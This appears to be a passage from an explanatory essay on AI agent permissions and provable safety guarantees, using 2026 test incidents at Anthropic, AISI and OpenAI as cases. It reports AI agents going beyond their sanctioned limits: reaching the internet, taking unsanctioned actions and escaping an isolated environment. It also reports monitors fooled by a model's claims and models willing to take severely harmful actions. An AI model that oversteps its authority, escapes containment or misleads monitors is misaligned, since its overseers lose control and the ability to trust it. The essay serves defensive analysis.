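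Anthropic intended its test machines to have no internet access, and its prompts told the models they had none. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration left internet access open in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, and neither company knew. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each affecting a different organization. It later found a fourth.

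A policy check could have compared the actual settings with the intended ones, as the officer compares two versions of a refund rule, and looked for any connection that only the actual settings allowed. If the intended settings allowed connections only to the simulated network, a solver would have returned a public internet address as a counterexample. An engineer could have found the same fault without a solver by trying to open a public website from a test machine. The policy check would have needed the settings of the machines that ran the tests, because the design documents would have shown only that the intended system was isolated.

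It also needed an agreed statement of what was intended. Anthropic attributes the open access to a misunderstanding with its partner, and Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. An invariant such as "no test machine can connect to a public address" would have given the two companies a precise sentence to agree or disagree with.

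Irregular describes another mistake that a tight policy would have made harmless. Its engineers invented a company name for one scenario, and the name matched a real internet domain. The models' instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target. If the network had allowed connections only to those addresses, the models could not have reached the real domain. A list of permitted addresses also stays reliable longer than a check that the name is unregistered because, as Irregular points out, people constantly register new domains.

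Finding a fault in permissions by reading what agents did takes a lot of work, as the searches for these incidents show. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. In its September assessment, Anthropic explains that its first search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage of that scan.

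The open connection, by contrast, existed in every run with the faulty settings, including those where nothing went wrong. One check could have found it before the first run. This is good evidence for checking permissions in advance, although it relies on hindsight, since nobody ran such a check at the time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its guidance for partners now calls for no internet access by default and for someone to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Prompts should also state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but later found serious fault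 with the models too. It still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### AISI's test: open access on purpose

AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

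AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It says it did so because the agents had to download tools for the task and because the test was meant to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons's summary of AISI's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI had isolated the test machines from its other systems, and no agent broke out.

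If AISI had compared the agents' actual access with their intended access, the result would have depended on how it had written the intended policy. If that policy was "agents may use the internet", the solver would have found no difference. A proof that the agents couldn't reach AISI's other systems would also have been correct, but the unsanctioned actions would still have been possible because the policy permitted them.

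If the intended policy had been "agents may download tools from these sites", the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as a request to post a message on a public website. But someone at AISI would first have had to turn the purpose of the access into that narrower permission. That is harder than it sounds because AISI's two reasons for the access require different permissions. A short list of download sites may be enough for fetching tools, but it doesn't realistically reflect what a human attacker can use. Even with a short list, many programmers publish their tools on sites that also accept uploads, so the rule would have to permit reading and forbid writing, and the gateway would have to inspect the traffic to enforce it.

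AISI reports that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a narrower grant was probably practical here too. It now requires an active justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. In October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most of its testing.

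### Different faults, different remedies

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed a third incident, in which its models left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. This access was neither accidental nor deliberate. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this a containment failure and AISI's case an authority failure, in which the agent could do more than it was meant to be authorized to do.

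| Tests | Access intended | Access available | Would comparing the two have shown a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Simulated network only | Open internet, by mistake | Yes, if the check used the real settings |
| AISI | Open internet | Open internet | No, unless AISI had first written a narrower rule |
| OpenAI | Isolated environment | A way out through an unknown flaw | No, because the flaw was in the software that enforced the isolation |

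The law firm Lowenstein warns that treating the three cases as one will lead to the wrong remedy. Verifying that the network was closed would have helped Anthropic. AISI had opened its network on purpose, so a narrower permission would have helped there instead, though it would not have repaired OpenAI's software.

Lowenstein also notes that, according to public accounts, none of the incidents happened in ordinary commercial use. The rates in these tests are therefore a poor guide to how often the retailer's agents would misuse their access, since those agents would have their usual safeguards and wouldn't be told to break into anything. But the faults in permissions could easily occur at a retailer. An outside contractor may misunderstand which connections to close, or a manager may grant broad access for a task that needs only a small part of it.

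The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) treats permissions as one of several controls. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them credentials that expire quickly, and working out in advance how they could misuse tools or network access. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### The dispute over provable guarantees

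Some researchers want to use proofs for much more than checking permissions. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI systems more capable than people, because even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

Under a proposed system of provable contracts, secure hardware would check that an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. The AI could write the proof itself, because a simple program can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Further contracts would control changes to the existing ones. The hardware check is in effect a gateway for physical machines, and the contracts that control changes are an invariant that protects the list of invariants.

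*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of such approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, and both kinds hold only relative to the world model. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where possible.

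The retailer's policy analysis fits this description on a small scale. Its world model is the schema and Cedar's rules for reaching a decision, its specification is the officer's list of invariants, and its verifier is the solver.

Critics accept the logic but doubt that anyone can build the world models needed for more ambitious guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive what will happen in the real world. Even if they did, the program would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that scientists don't yet know what all of human DNA does, and that the proof would also require quantum chemistry. He broadly supports using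 AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

Supporters reply, correctly, that AI is making proofs much easier to produce, but this only partly answers the critics' objection. Faster proving can't show how a new virus would spread if nobody has measured the facts the proof needs. AI could also speed up biology and supply some of those facts, so the objection is stronger as a claim about the next few years than about what is possible at all.

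### Why permissions are easier to prove things about

Cedar's rules define what the gateway is supposed to do, and programmers wrote the gateway to follow them. The production code can still depart from the rules, as Cedar's developers found, but they can correct the code. A formula for a virus is different because it approximates something that already existed, so a biologist who finds a mismatch has to correct the formula.

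The solver also needs no measurements of the starting conditions, because its proof covers every possible request. A proof about a physical process would usually be useless if it had to cover every possible starting condition, because some of those conditions lead to disaster whatever the AI does.

The critics' objection applies again when an invariant concerns something beyond the gateway. Suppose some of the retailer's agents control the refrigeration in a food warehouse, and the policy permits settings from 1 to 4 °C. The officer can prove that the gateway never passes on a setting above 4 °C, but not that the milk stays below 4 °C, because that also depends on the insulation, the compressor and how long the staff leave the doors open.

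Engineers understand refrigeration well enough to add a safety margin. They could assume the hottest day on record and doors open a third of the time, then prove that the milk stays cold under those assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues have this kind of cautious world model in mind. Nobody knows how to choose a comparable margin for a new virus. How far provable guarantees can extend therefore has to be judged separately for each system, based on how well people understand it.

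Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that social systems can be precisely modelled, which is harder to accept. A support agent that can't read payroll could write to a human payroll clerk, pose as a manager and ask what someone earns. No formal model can establish whether the clerk will answer. The officer could forbid support agents from writing to the payroll department, but can't forbid them from writing to customers, who can also be deceived.

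A specification that looks purely digital may still depend on people. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a system that provably met this specification would still admit a thief with a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential.

They argue that intelligence can't defeat a proof. A more capable agent can't make a proved statement false, but it is more likely to discover that one of the proof's assumptions is false. In OpenAI's case, a proof that the network rules allowed no way out could have been correct, but it would have assumed that the software enforcing those rules had no flaws. The retailer can't treat last year's proof as equally strong protection against this year's agents unless someone has rechecked its assumptions.

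### Monitoring, human review and training

Companies also use monitoring, human review and training to limit harms that permissions don't prevent, and the evidence for each is mixed. When Anthropic tested monitors on its incidents, new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that its environment was simulated as true. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Human review stopped the most serious attempt in AISI's test, but AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Training can affect an agent's behaviour even where there is no gateway. Anthropic simulated a test that agents could complete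 only by going outside its stated limits. Two newer Claude models were willing to take severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real behaviour. These results come from different tests, so they can't show which safeguard works best. At the retailer, a monitor might flag the supplier's new bank account, a person could phone the supplier before the first payment, and a better-trained agent might have questioned the invoice.
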